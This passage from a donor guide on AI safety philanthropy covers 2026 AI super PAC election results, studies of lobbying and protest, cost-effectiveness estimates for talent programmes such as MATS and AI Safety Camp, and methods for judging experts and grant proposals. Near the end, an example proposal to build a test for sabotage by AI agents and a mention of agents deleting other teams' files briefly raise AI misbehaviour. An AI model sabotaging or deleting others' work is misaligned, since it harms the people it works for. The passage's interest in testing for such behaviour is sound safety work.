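| Darline Graham | US Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for, from the Leading the Future network | Lost |
| Jackie Elward | California State Assembly | Nearly $4 million for an opponent, from a super PAC with two Silicon Valley funders | Won |
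| Doug Fiefia | Utah State Senate | Campaigned against AI super PACs | Won |

The first two rows come from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), the third from KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026), and the last from Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Bores lost even though Public First, the network on the safety side, spent nearly twice as much on the race as Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a halt to building new data centres, so the seat still went to a supporter of regulation. Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks began, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's organisation campaigned for the RAISE Act, so he isn't neutral, but it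 is plausible that the attacks wasted $8 million by making Bores better known.

Fiefia's win matters because he is a Republican who kept supporting AI regulation after the White House pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency. Voters moved him up from the state House to the state Senate.

Win rates can mislead donors when they include races that the backed candidate was already expected to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI groups have copied, advertised a success rate of about 92%, but White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The same caution applies to groups that a safety donor might like. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that Tomorrow Together, a PAC supporting limits on AI and data centres, won all six of its races. To judge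 that record, a donor would need to know how many of the six were competitive.

The national swing makes the results even harder to interpret. According to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites, most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine losses for the crypto and AI super PACs in the first twelve competitive races called. Some of those candidates would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements.

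Most voters didn't choose on the basis of AI either. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a poll in which fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as their single most important issue. In another poll, quoted by Hiscott and Hendrycks, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Both can be true, since a voter can care about AI and care more about the price of food. The campaigns did little to make AI a higher priority for voters. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* found that most of the advertising paid for by AI groups didn't mention AI and was about subjects such as healthcare and corruption.

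Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those results show anger at the industry, but people who oppose a data centre nearby don't necessarily support audits of frontier models.

Even so, the new Congress gives lobbyists more opportunities. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although AI decided few votes outside local contests. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide because many different kinds of Democrat won. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, asks whether Democrats can avoid repeating the mistakes they made with social media. Hashim's early estimate gave the Democrats up to 56 senators, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. President Trump can also veto whatever passes, so any federal law before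 2029 will almost certainly need Republican support.

### What research on lobbying and protest can add

AI policy is too new to have produced much evidence of its own, so donors have to rely on evidence from other fields. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed a random sample of 98 Washington lobbying issues for four years. On about six in ten, policy didn't change at all, but when it did change, the change was often large. The side with more money did little better than the other side. Dickens points to another finding, that employing former government officials was one of the few good predictors of success, and suggests that AI safety groups hire them.

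The sample covered ordinary business in Congress around 2000, including many issues that few voters had heard of. AI now gets far more attention, which should make policy change more likely. The status quo probably still has an advantage, which hinders safety groups that want a comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, since none exists, and helps those that only want to stop Congress from cancelling state laws. All else being equal, the defensive campaign should be easier to win.

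Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied energy bills in the Congress of 2007 and 2008, using lobbying records and a mathematical model in which companies on both sides decide how much to spend. Spending changed a policy's chance of becoming law very little, yet the companies' average return was more than 130% because the policies were worth so much to them. For example, if a company would gain $3 billion from a rule, raising the rule's chance of becoming law by a tenth of a percentage point has an expected value of $3 million, so the company can sensibly pay $1 million to do it.

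A donor who fears extinction could reason in the same way, as the stakes are larger than any company's profits. But Kang could estimate what an energy rule was worth to a company, while the donor can only guess what an AI law is worth to humanity, and an enormous guess will make almost any lobbying look worthwhile. Kang's finding is more useful as a warning about how little lobbying may change a bill's chances. An advocacy group that claims its next $1 million will raise a federal bill's chances by ten percentage points is claiming a far larger effect than energy companies seem to have achieved.

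The best studies of protests use the weather. Rain keeps people at home but has little to do with their politics, so comparing wet and dry places comes close to an experiment. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) makes this comparison for the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009. More people attended where the day was dry, and Republicans won more votes in those places in the 2010 elections. The increase in votes was larger than the increase in attendance, so the rallies must have affected people who weren't there.

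In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied protests in the American civil rights era. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by about 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests in 1968 pushed white voters towards the Republicans, an effect Wasow also tested using rainfall data.

Dickens reviewed research of this kind in 2025 and became fairly confident that peaceful protests help. But the good evidence is about nationwide movements, and Dickens found none on small protests. This gap matters because AI protests are small. A few dozen people outside a company's office are more like a rained-off Tea Party rally than a successful one. The studies also measured votes for a party, and no major American party has made stopping superintelligence its cause.

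PauseAI US, the protest group Dickens gave most to in 2024, also organises letters to Congress, which Dickens thinks may be its most important work. A donor to such a group should also look at work like this, since it may not depend on drawing a crowd.

### Could advocacy make things worse?

The worst possibility is that advocacy backfires. Dickens accepts that much past advocacy backfired because people who heard that AI would be hugely powerful concluded that they should build it first. To avoid this, Dickens wants advocates to stress that misaligned AI is dangerous whoever builds it. A donor without technical knowledge can check a group's website for that message. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* applies this check to the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group that mentions the danger of an adversary reaching human-level AI before the United States. Dickens worries that such language encourages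 a race, even if the group doesn't intend it.

Dickens also argues that if peaceful protests don't backfire, quieter kinds of advocacy probably don't either. This reply is weaker, because a clumsy lobbyist causes different problems from an angry crowd. A lobbyist can lose a legislator's trust for years, and a rainfall study wouldn't detect that. Dickens admits to having no direct evidence here, and says that some people whose views deserve respect think advocacy backfires by default. A donor who doesn't know their reasons can't dismiss their view.

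Partisanship is a more immediate risk after November. If regulating AI comes to look like a Democratic project, a Republican such as Fiefia will find it harder to support, and a later Republican majority could undo it. Stan notes that Public First has a separate arm for each party, which should help, but secrecy about its donors does not. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without revealing the donors. This is legal, but embarrassing for a group that wants AI companies to be more open.

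### Are weak laws worth having?

The state laws in the table may not achieve anything, and a weak law might make legislators feel that they have dealt with the problem. Dickens looked briefly at historical examples and found that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not. Environmental law began weak and grew stricter. The sequence from SB 53 to the Illinois audits fits that pattern, though two years and a few states are limited evidence.

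Dickens doubts that modest rules would prevent extinction but supports them anyway, partly because they could make stronger measures possible. Whistleblower protections might expose dangerous behaviour and increase concern. If governments monitored computing power, they could more easily enforce a halt. For a donor who thinks only a halt would help, the main value of a law like SB 53 is that it could make a stronger law possible, and that matters only if the stronger law follows.

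A rule can also slow careful developers more than careless ones. The size of this problem depends on the rule. A requirement to publish a safety framework adds little work for a company that already has one, so it falls mainly on companies that don't. A ban in one country, however, stops everyone who obeys it and leaves foreign competitors free to continue. Dickens prefers international agreements for this reason, but has no plan for getting one and says in the report that the objection can't be dealt with concisely. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe an ongoing dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop or to keep the most responsible ones ahead. A donor who takes the second view has reason to be wary of groups campaigning for a national ban.

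### The cost of waiting

Advanced AI might cure diseases, so slowing it down could lead to deaths it would have prevented. Dickens answers that if future generations matter about as much as living people, even a long delay does little harm compared with a risk of extinction. Many donors won't accept that premise, but the argument works without it. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths. The delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the break-even point falls to 0.075 percentage points.

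The calculation depends on whether a delay lowers the risk at all. A year's delay might easily lower it if researchers make progress in that time, but would not if companies simply wait.

### Washington could cancel the state laws

Leading the Future wants one national set of rules that overrides state laws. If it succeeds, money spent on advocacy in California and New York could suddenly lose much of its effect. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order to discourage state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal them, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge them in court.

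The change of control in Congress reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Some Democrats might accept an override in exchange for a decent national standard, and that could be a good bargain. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes federal policy in 2026 as erratic, "a licensing regime by executive fiat" that is sometimes draconian and sometimes lax. A national law could replace that with rules that companies and regulators can plan around. Even if state laws were overridden, they would have been useful as a model for the national law and as something their supporters could trade. A donor should ask a group that works in the states what it would do if Congress proposed such a deal.

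It is also hard to credit any one group with the result of the 2025 vote. PauseAI US and many other organisations asked their supporters to write to Congress against the ban, and 40 state attorneys general also objected. The margin was 98 votes, so the result would surely have been the same without PauseAI US or any other single opponent. But if all of them had assumed this and done nothing, the ban might have passed.

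Close contests have the opposite problem. If five groups were each essential to passing a bill, all five can truthfully say it would have failed without them, and a donor who adds up their claims will count the same law five times. Neither case has a neat solution, but a donor can ask a legislator's staff what a particular group did that nobody else was doing. Having drafted a clause that made it into the final law is better evidence of a group's influence than being one of fifty listed supporters.

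### Are politicians a better buy than lobbyists?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI policy, wrote on 1 October 2025 that some opportunities to give to politicians and PACs "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s", meaning 501(c)(4) groups. This much-repeated estimate appeared in a comment under *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* US permanent residents willing to give at least $20,000 could ask for details in private.

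The comment contains no calculation, and its claim is narrower than the one people repeat, since it covers particular opportunities in the autumn of 2025 rather than politicians in general. The closest thing to a public argument is Eric Neyman's essay *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, in which he thanks Stein-Perlman for comments. Neyman called the campaign one of the best donation opportunities he had ever encountered. Bores's defeat doesn't prove him wrong, because a good bet can still lose, but who won is a bigger problem for his claim.

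A gift to a candidate is worth the increase in their chance of winning multiplied by how much better they would be than whoever wins otherwise. Suppose $1 million raises a candidate's chance by two percentage points. If the rival would be useless on AI, the gift buys 2% of the value of having a good legislator. Suppose also that this is five times what the best lobbying group would achieve with the same money. If the rival turns out to be 80% as good as the candidate, the gift buys only 0.4%, the same as giving to the lobbying group. Lasher, who co-sponsored Bores's bill, may have been that kind of rival. Bores's supporters would reply that writing a law takes more knowledge and commitment than co-sponsoring it, and that a single expert can matter a lot in a Congress with few of them.

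Some political gifts may be unusually valuable. The law caps what one person can give to a candidate or an ordinary PAC, so a rich funder can't provide all the money needed alone. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation told Dickens that its PAC depends on small donors for this reason, even though the organisation may be well funded. Few people in AI safety were giving to candidates when Stein-Perlman made the estimate, and early money can help a campaign raise more.

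Much of that changed during 2026. In the Bores race alone, Public First spent about $15 million. Under the logarithmic rule, a dollar added to $15 million of support has a fifteenth of the effect of a dollar added to $1 million. The effect of direct gifts probably fell by less than that, because super PAC advertising is a poor substitute for money that a campaign controls. But a drop much smaller than fifteenfold could still erase a fivefold advantage.

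The next congressional elections are two years away, and the candidates and their opponents will be different. A donor who hears the figure repeated in December 2026 should ask which candidate it refers to, what the likely rival thinks about AI, and which lobbying group the candidate is being compared with. An adviser who can't answer these questions for a new race is repeating a figure from an earlier one. In the comment, Stein-Perlman named two lobbying groups as good uses of money at the time, the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project, but believed the first already had funding for most of 2026.

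## Testing the case for field-building

The main argument for field-building is that training people to do research or advocacy may cost less than paying for the work. If $40,000 of training turns a physicist into an alignment researcher who stays in the field for ten years, the donor has spent $4,000 per year of research, far less than a year's salary. The argument also applies to policy specialists, and most strongly to founders, who may go on to employ dozens of people.

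### Working out the multiplier

The size of the multiplier depends on how many participants enter the field, and on how many of those would have entered anyway:

cost per additional person = cost per participant ÷ (share who enter the field × share of entrants who needed the programme)

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small project teams with a research mentor, has published enough data to fill in the formula. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) assumed that a camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, or $600 to $3,000 per person. It followed 101 people who had attended three online camps. Of these, 21 published work on AI for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp projects. After looking more closely at their earlier research experience, Arb judged that the camp had plausibly changed the careers of eight of the 21.

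Of the participants, 21% entered the field, and 38% of those needed the camp to do so, which makes 7.9% of all participants. Each additional researcher therefore cost about $38,000 at $3,000 a place, or about $7,600 at $600 a place. Arb's own middle estimates, which use rounder numbers, range from $12,000 to $30,000. The camp's organisers commissioned the study and Arb's directors are former participants, so a sceptic might prefer the higher figure.

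Arb also estimated that a grant to support an existing safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. If a new researcher works for ten years, $38,000 of training comes to $3,800 a year, about a twentieth as much. But somebody still has to pay the new researcher's salary. If a university, company or government does, safety donors pay only for the training. If safety donors pay the salary too, the ten years cost them another $800,000, which they could have spent on researchers who needed no training. The multiplier therefore holds only if others pay the salaries or the field has more money than good people to spend it on.

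The value of training also depends on who the employer would otherwise have hired. If the new researcher takes a job that would have gone to somebody 90% as good, the training has added only a tenth of a researcher, and a full year's worth of extra research costs $38,000. That is about half the cost of supporting an existing researcher, up from a twentieth before this adjustment.

### What the programmes publish

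Most programmes report where their graduates work, which covers only the first share in the formula. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes.

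| Programme | Published outcome | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | 80% work on AI safety or security, and 10% co-founded a start-up in the field | MATS, in a call for applications |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 61% worked full-time on AI safety within five months, and 17% had found no job | MATS, in a retrospective |
| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Recruitment posts |
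| BlueDot Impact | 25% "land impactful roles within six months" | BlueDot, with no definition or method |
| Nine fellowships together | About 80% still work in AI safety | An outsider's review of more than 600 profiles |

The last row is from Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, which describes the result as a rough indication more than a conclusion. Clay is still looking for help with the harder question of what the fellows would have done without the fellowship.

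BlueDot Impact's 25% is hard to reconcile with its other figures. It says it has trained over 7,000 people, and that hundreds of them now work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. A quarter of 7,000 is 1,750, but BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said in October 2026 that only two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. Either BlueDot trained more than half of those people, or the 25% covers a smaller group or relies on a looser definition of an impactful role. The second explanation is much more likely, especially as BlueDot also teaches biosecurity.

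MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, publishes more about its results than most programmes. In its 2024 alumni survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers. Thomas-Walters points instead to the 30% who said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without help. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that Apollo would not exist without MATS. One such case could justify a good deal of spending on people who didn't need the help.

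MATS (2026) also analysed a survey of 123 alumni from the third quarter of 2025, and warns that engaged and successful people were more likely to reply. Asked what they had gained, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Three of those four help a person get hired without making them better at the job. They may still save time for employers with hundreds of applications to read, since a place at MATS is a useful signal, but that is a smaller benefit than adding a researcher to the field.

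The missing comparison makes it very hard to estimate what MATS spends to add one researcher to the field. In autumn 2026 MATS gave each fellow $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. Over ten weeks that comes to about $30,000 per fellow, before housing, travel and staff. If 80% of fellows enter the field and half of those needed the programme to do so, each additional researcher costs $75,000. If only one in ten of those who enter needed it, the cost is $375,000.

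A better test would be fairly cheap. All 17 programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, so Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar, because small differences in score predict very little. When a senior researcher reviewed early ratings of 60 junior researchers, one of the two who had done best had initially been rated "below average". Anyone could then check public profiles to see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. If 60% of those admitted and 50% of the near misses were, the programme's effect would be about ten percentage points, not 60.

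Single cohorts are too small for a near-miss study, so several programmes would have to combine their data. Somebody from ML4Good, which runs training camps, said that the best three participants out of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a comparison near the cut-off can't measure the effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Ryan Kidd of MATS argued against a different test, in which people would be admitted by lottery, because mentors are volunteers who want the best fellows and there may be only a few years left. That is a fair objection to a lottery, but the near-miss study uses past applicants and disrupts nobody.

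Kidd adds that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results, so the largest funder may know more than the public does. In response to the audit, ML4Good published its own assessment and intends to add a comparison group for its next cohort. A donor who likes field-building could do more good by helping to pay for a joint study than by paying for a few more places.

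### Are people scarcer than money?

Staff time is still the main limit on Coefficient Giving's growth, and it says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Manifund counts 43 Coefficient Giving grantmaking staff on AI teams, so $1 billion a year comes to roughly $23 million each. To get more out of its staff, Coefficient Giving now requires active approval from only one person besides the investigator for a typical grant, and the $10 million for Tsimerman's mathematics institute went through 12 days after the first conversation. A small donor can do little about the staff shortage directly, because Coefficient Giving doesn't need money to hire grantmakers. Its careers page also listed no open roles in mid-October, a month after it said it was hiring aggressively.

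It is also short of people to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, seeks founders for new AI safety organisations, and its page calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress". The project employs talent scouts, pays a bounty for successful referrals and holds pitch days. Funding starts at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million for an organisation ready to grow.

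EA Funds reached a similar view when it set up the Transformative AI Fund in August. It expects a lot of money to arrive soon and thinks too few organisations exist to use it. It also says the field has many courses and fellowships for individuals but much less help for people starting organisations. A potential founder has to choose between a safe job and months of uncertain fundraising, and EA Funds thinks a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens.

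These claims come from organisations whose plans depend on them. Thomas-Walters has seen no public test of whether the field is short of talent, though one would be easy to design. It could measure how long jobs stay vacant, how often employers advertise them again, and why searches fail.

Junior researchers, at least, don't seem to be scarce, judging by the available numbers. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If Erwan is right about its size, the field would have to almost double in a year to employ them all. Clay found that over 10% of fellows go on to another fellowship, so there will be some overlap, but the imbalance is still large. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded that a lack of senior researchers to supervise newcomers was limiting hiring,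 and that AI was making this worse by raising the standard for junior hires. Żurek's list of shortages includes experienced operators, field-builders and grantmakers as well as mentors.

So the shortage of people justifies only some kinds of field-building. Another introductory course mostly adds applicants for existing jobs, while a programme that produces a research manager or a founder creates more jobs for those applicants. MATS seems to have reached the same conclusion, since its autumn 2026 round included a new track for founders and field-builders.

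Some funders prefer to fund direct work. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, gave low priority to talent programmes when recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because there was plenty of good direct work to support and other funders seemed likely to favour talent. The prediction about other funders looks right. BlueDot has now raised $71 million, and Kairos, another talent organisation, recently raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering around 80 people. Mowshowitz also gave a counterargument, that new money from OpenAI and Anthropic employees would make it more valuable to expand the pool of recipients. Anthropic's stock market listing has strengthened that argument, but mainly for new organisations.

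The large programmes have little need for small gifts. A $10,000 donation would add about 0.01% to what BlueDot has raised. AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder, so the same gift would cover 3% to 17% of its annual budget. Before giving, the donor should check how closely today's camps resemble the ones Arb studied.

### Late returns and jobs at AI companies

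Training takes time to produce results. In the 2025 MATS survey, at least 70% of respondents from the three oldest cohorts in the analysis had published something since the fellowship, compared with 40% and 33% in the two newest. Kidd says the most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, usually take six to 18 months to appear. If Irving is right that superintelligence is two or three years away, someone starting a fellowship in early 2027 may have two useful years at best. In the earlier example, where the employer had a candidate 90% as good, a year's worth of extra research would then cost $190,000. Supporting an existing researcher for $80,000 would be better, provided nobody else was going to do it.

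A donor who is unsure about the date can discount later years instead of ignoring them. In one calculation in the discussion under Arb's report, each year's work is worth 20% less than the previous year's. Ten years of research are then worth about four and a half years at full value, and a three-year delay before the person starts halves that. Grants for experienced people to change careers lose less to delay than courses for students. BlueDot took over Coefficient Giving's programme of such grants in September, and decides on its own in 12 days on average.

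Graduates may also help AI companies build more powerful models. In its 2024 analysis, MATS listed three alumni who described their work as advancing AI capabilities, two of them on teams at Anthropic that train new models. Three may be an undercount, because more than half of alumni didn't answer the survey, and those who had left safety work had less reason to reply. The 2025 survey doesn't show how many alumni do such work, because its categories for safety organisations and frontier developers must overlap heavily. In six of its nine cohorts, at least 80% of respondents fall into each category.

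Each such move may do little harm, because Anthropic has many strong applicants and would have hired someone else. The benefit of a placement can be small for the same reason. A graduate who joins a company's safety team may do a lot of good, because the company can use a training method that works there directly in its next model. But donors who want research that no developer controls get little from paying to train a company's future staff. Coefficient Giving now thinks many employees of frontier developers would achieve more by leaving to start their own projects, and Tailwind is partly meant to persuade them to leave.

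### Training for policy and advocacy

Training for policy work looks scarcer than training for research. Only two of the 17 audited programmes, the Talos Fellowship in Europe and the Horizon Fellowship in the United States, exist mainly to prepare people for policy jobs, though several others accept some policy fellows. None exists mainly to train lobbyists or campaigners. Policy places also seem harder to get. GovAI took about one applicant in 220 in 2025, while MATS made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants in summer 2026, or one in 18. The gap may partly reflect how long each application takes, and neither ratio shows how many applicants were good enough.

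Even when training is scarce, funding more of it isn't always the best choice. The lobbying research that Dickens relies on favours former government officials as lobbyists, and a three-month fellowship can't provide that experience. An advocacy group that needs contacts in Congress would probably gain more from money to hire one experienced lobbyist than from ten new fellowship graduates.

Junior government jobs are more promising. Recent alumni of GovAI programmes went to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, as well as to Google DeepMind. A research group that turns down a MATS graduate can usually hire somebody nearly as good, but a senator's office without a GovAI graduate may hire a generalist who knows little about AI. If the next-best candidate would be half as useful in the role, rather than 90% as useful, each placement adds five times as much. AI agents can already test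 training methods, but they are less likely to replace someone who advises a senator in person. No programme has published evidence on who would otherwise have filled these posts, but a donor can ask a programme for the names of a few employers and ask them who else they would have hired.

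## Judging a proposal without technical knowledge

After choosing an area, a donor still has to judge whether a particular group is any good. That usually means relying on experts, who often disagree. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) compares the novice to a juror choosing between two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

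### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can examine: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, how qualified people rate the experts (including through credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Several of these are hard to use in AI safety, where experts often share funders, friends and employers.

Most of an expert's argument rests on claims that only other experts can check, but a donor can still watch how a debate goes. Goldman counts it as some evidence of greater expertise if one researcher has a reply to every objection and a rival doesn't. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that a well-prepared debater will look better than a real expert who argues badly. A polished reply is therefore weak evidence of expertise, but if a group has left a serious public objection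 unanswered for months, the donor should ask why.

Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they got their opinions from one another. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a funder supports 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. The funder's support then raises the chance that a proposal is good from 50% to 67%. If a second funder with the same record investigates separately and also supports the proposal, the chance rises to 80%. If the second funder copies the first, the chance stays at 67%. If the second funder copies only some of the time, supporting 90% of the good proposals the first supported and 60% of the bad ones, its support raises the chance to 75%.

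Goldman concludes that an extra opinion adds nothing if its holder would be just as likely to agree with a mistake as with a correct view. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this isn't true in general. People who chose carefully whom to follow may provide a little evidence. Even so, a donor shouldn't treat five endorsements as if each came from a separate investigation.

People in AI safety move between the organisations whose opinions a donor might want to compare. Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from the field's largest funder to a frontier developer in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Carlsmith had led the team that examined the beliefs behind the funder's choice of causes, and was going to help design Claude's character. Advisers can also have friends at the organisations they recommend. Mowshowitz named Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion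 site LessWrong, as the best place to give, and disclosed long relationships with everyone involved and a seat on the board of its former parent organisation. The recommendation may be right, but a donor also needs at least one from somebody without those ties.

Finding an independent expert can be difficult. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on AI safety or AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased decisions. About 83% of collaborations between authors stayed within one field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Co-authorship doesn't show who agrees with whom, and the study leaves out unreviewed papers. But a donor who asks three safety researchers for an opinion may well be asking members of the same social circle.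 Some ethics researchers would be more independent, but they reject the donor's premise because they regard work on extinction risk as a distraction.

Levy adds that all scientists rely on their colleagues, so it takes knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from herding. A donor without that knowledge can ask each expert what they checked themselves. An expert's agreement adds evidence if they reran the code or thought through the objections first, but not if they only heard good things at a conference.

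Credentials also reflect expert agreement, because established experts award them. A doctorate in machine learning shows that a person can run experiments, though not that the experiments will reduce risk. A safety grant is more relevant, but the donor may have already counted the opinions of the people who awarded it.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a review of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Employees of AI developers may own shares that would fall if the public thought the products were dangerous, while safety nonprofits can raise more money when donors are worried. Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its results to win funding. Opinions that go against the speaker's interests are therefore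 the most useful, as when the head of one research group recommends a competitor.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become obvious later. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on the day will know. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that the novice lacks.

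Grantmakers have track records too. *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising post by Manifund, reports that four of its regrantors (people who give away other people's money on their own judgement) put $143,000 into the research group Timaeus in August 2023. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which won the $160 million grant. The regrantors succeeded in spotting the group early, although the later grant shows only that another funder agreed with them, not that the research worked. Manifund also chose this example. Its *Where regrantors give* lists all 331 grants from the programme, with the reasons for them, so a donor could pick ten from 2023 at random and see what became of them.

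### When outsiders can't see the result

A track record helps a novice only if they can recognise good results. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen trusts aeronautical engineers because planes rarely fall out of the sky. Outsiders can't check the theories of particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on them, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders can't judge its results either directly or through a connected field, so that only an expert can recognise another expert.

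Only some alignment research can be tested directly so far. Work to stop AI agents from deleting other teams' files has a clear test, because anyone can see whether a file was deleted, but nobody can yet tell whether a theory will keep a superintelligent system under control. For research of the second kind, a donor can look for more visible evidence, such as engineers using the group's methods in systems that have to work. A friend who builds machine-learning products could also say whether the group's experiments look competent, even if that friend knows little about alignment.

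Nguyen mainly worries that mistakes on an island reinforce themselves. A donor with a mistaken view of AI picks advisers who share it, and they recommend others who share it too. This can happen even if everyone involved is diligent and honest. Levy is similarly pessimistic about Goldman's criteria. He thinks they mostly help people extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. A donor whose advisers all came from one website or one friend should therefore talk to somebody who rejects the advisers' shared assumptions before giving a large sum.

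### Vetting a proposal step by step

Lightcone Commons, a platform for funders, warns that applicants have a strong incentive to oversell themselves and that very few signs of a good grant are reliable. A donor can judge a proposal more easily by breaking it into parts, some of which can be assessed without technical knowledge.

Start by writing down the theory of change, meaning the steps that lead from the gift to lower risk. Suppose a group wants money to build a test for sabotage by AI agents. The donor's rough guesses might be:

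1. The test works (60%).
2. A developer agrees to run it (30%).
3. It finds a problem that the developer's own tests missed (50%).
4. The developer fixes the problem before release (50%).

Multiplying these gives a 4.5% chance that the project prevents the release of a faulty model. The numbers are guesses, but writing them down helps the donor see where the proposal is weakest. Perfecting the test would raise the chance only to 7.5%, while a firm agreement with a developer would raise it to 15%. If the group wants to spend everything on the test and hasn't spoken to a developer, the donor has found a serious problem without needing to understand how the test works.

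A donor can next ask what outsiders have done with the group's earlier work. Using a tool, repeating an experiment or putting a clause into a bill takes outsiders time or puts their reputation at risk, so it is better evidence than praise. A new group won't have much to show, but its founders should have something from previous jobs.

The donor can then ask what result would show that the project had failed, and by when. If the group answers before receiving the money, the donor has something to check a year later. Good research often fails, so failure alone isn't a reason to stop giving. But a group that can't say what would count as failure probably won't notice if its project fails.

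The donor should also find out who else declined to fund the work, and why. Mowshowitz points out that the best of the easily recognised opportunities probably have funding already, so those still looking include some that others rejected for good reason. A single refusal is weak evidence. If a funder refuses 60% of good proposals and 90% of bad ones, a refusal lowers the chance that a proposal is good from 50% to 40%. The reason for the refusal matters more. "They doubted that we could hire anyone" should worry a donor far more than "they don't fund lobbying" or "we were too small for them to assess". If the group doesn't know the reason, the donor can ask the funder.

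Finally, a donor can ask what the next $10,000 would buy. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives two budgets for 2026, one of $4.1 million for about 13 staff and one of $5.1 million for about 16. The extra $1 million would pay for three more people at about $324,000 each, including overheads, so $10,000 would buy roughly a week and a half of one person's time. The donor can then ask what the new people would work on.

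Mowshowitz warns against considering only what the next dollar would fund. If donors pay only for work that would otherwise stop, groups learn to put their best projects at risk, and those that protect their core work receive less. A donor can reasonably support a well-run group whose best programme is already funded, particularly if it has done exceptional work before.

The amount of checking should be proportional to the size of the gift. Asking who has used the work may be enough for a $200 gift, while a $50,000 gift justifies all five steps and a few phone calls. Mowshowitz, who has assessed applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, admits that he had to rely heavily on heuristics because he lacked time.

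### Questions for research, policy and advocacy groups

The answers in these tables are invented. Each good answer includes a detail that the donor could check with somebody else.

For a research group:

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What result would make you drop this method? | "If it fails on tests that another team wrote, we'll stop and publish that." | "Every result will teach us something." |
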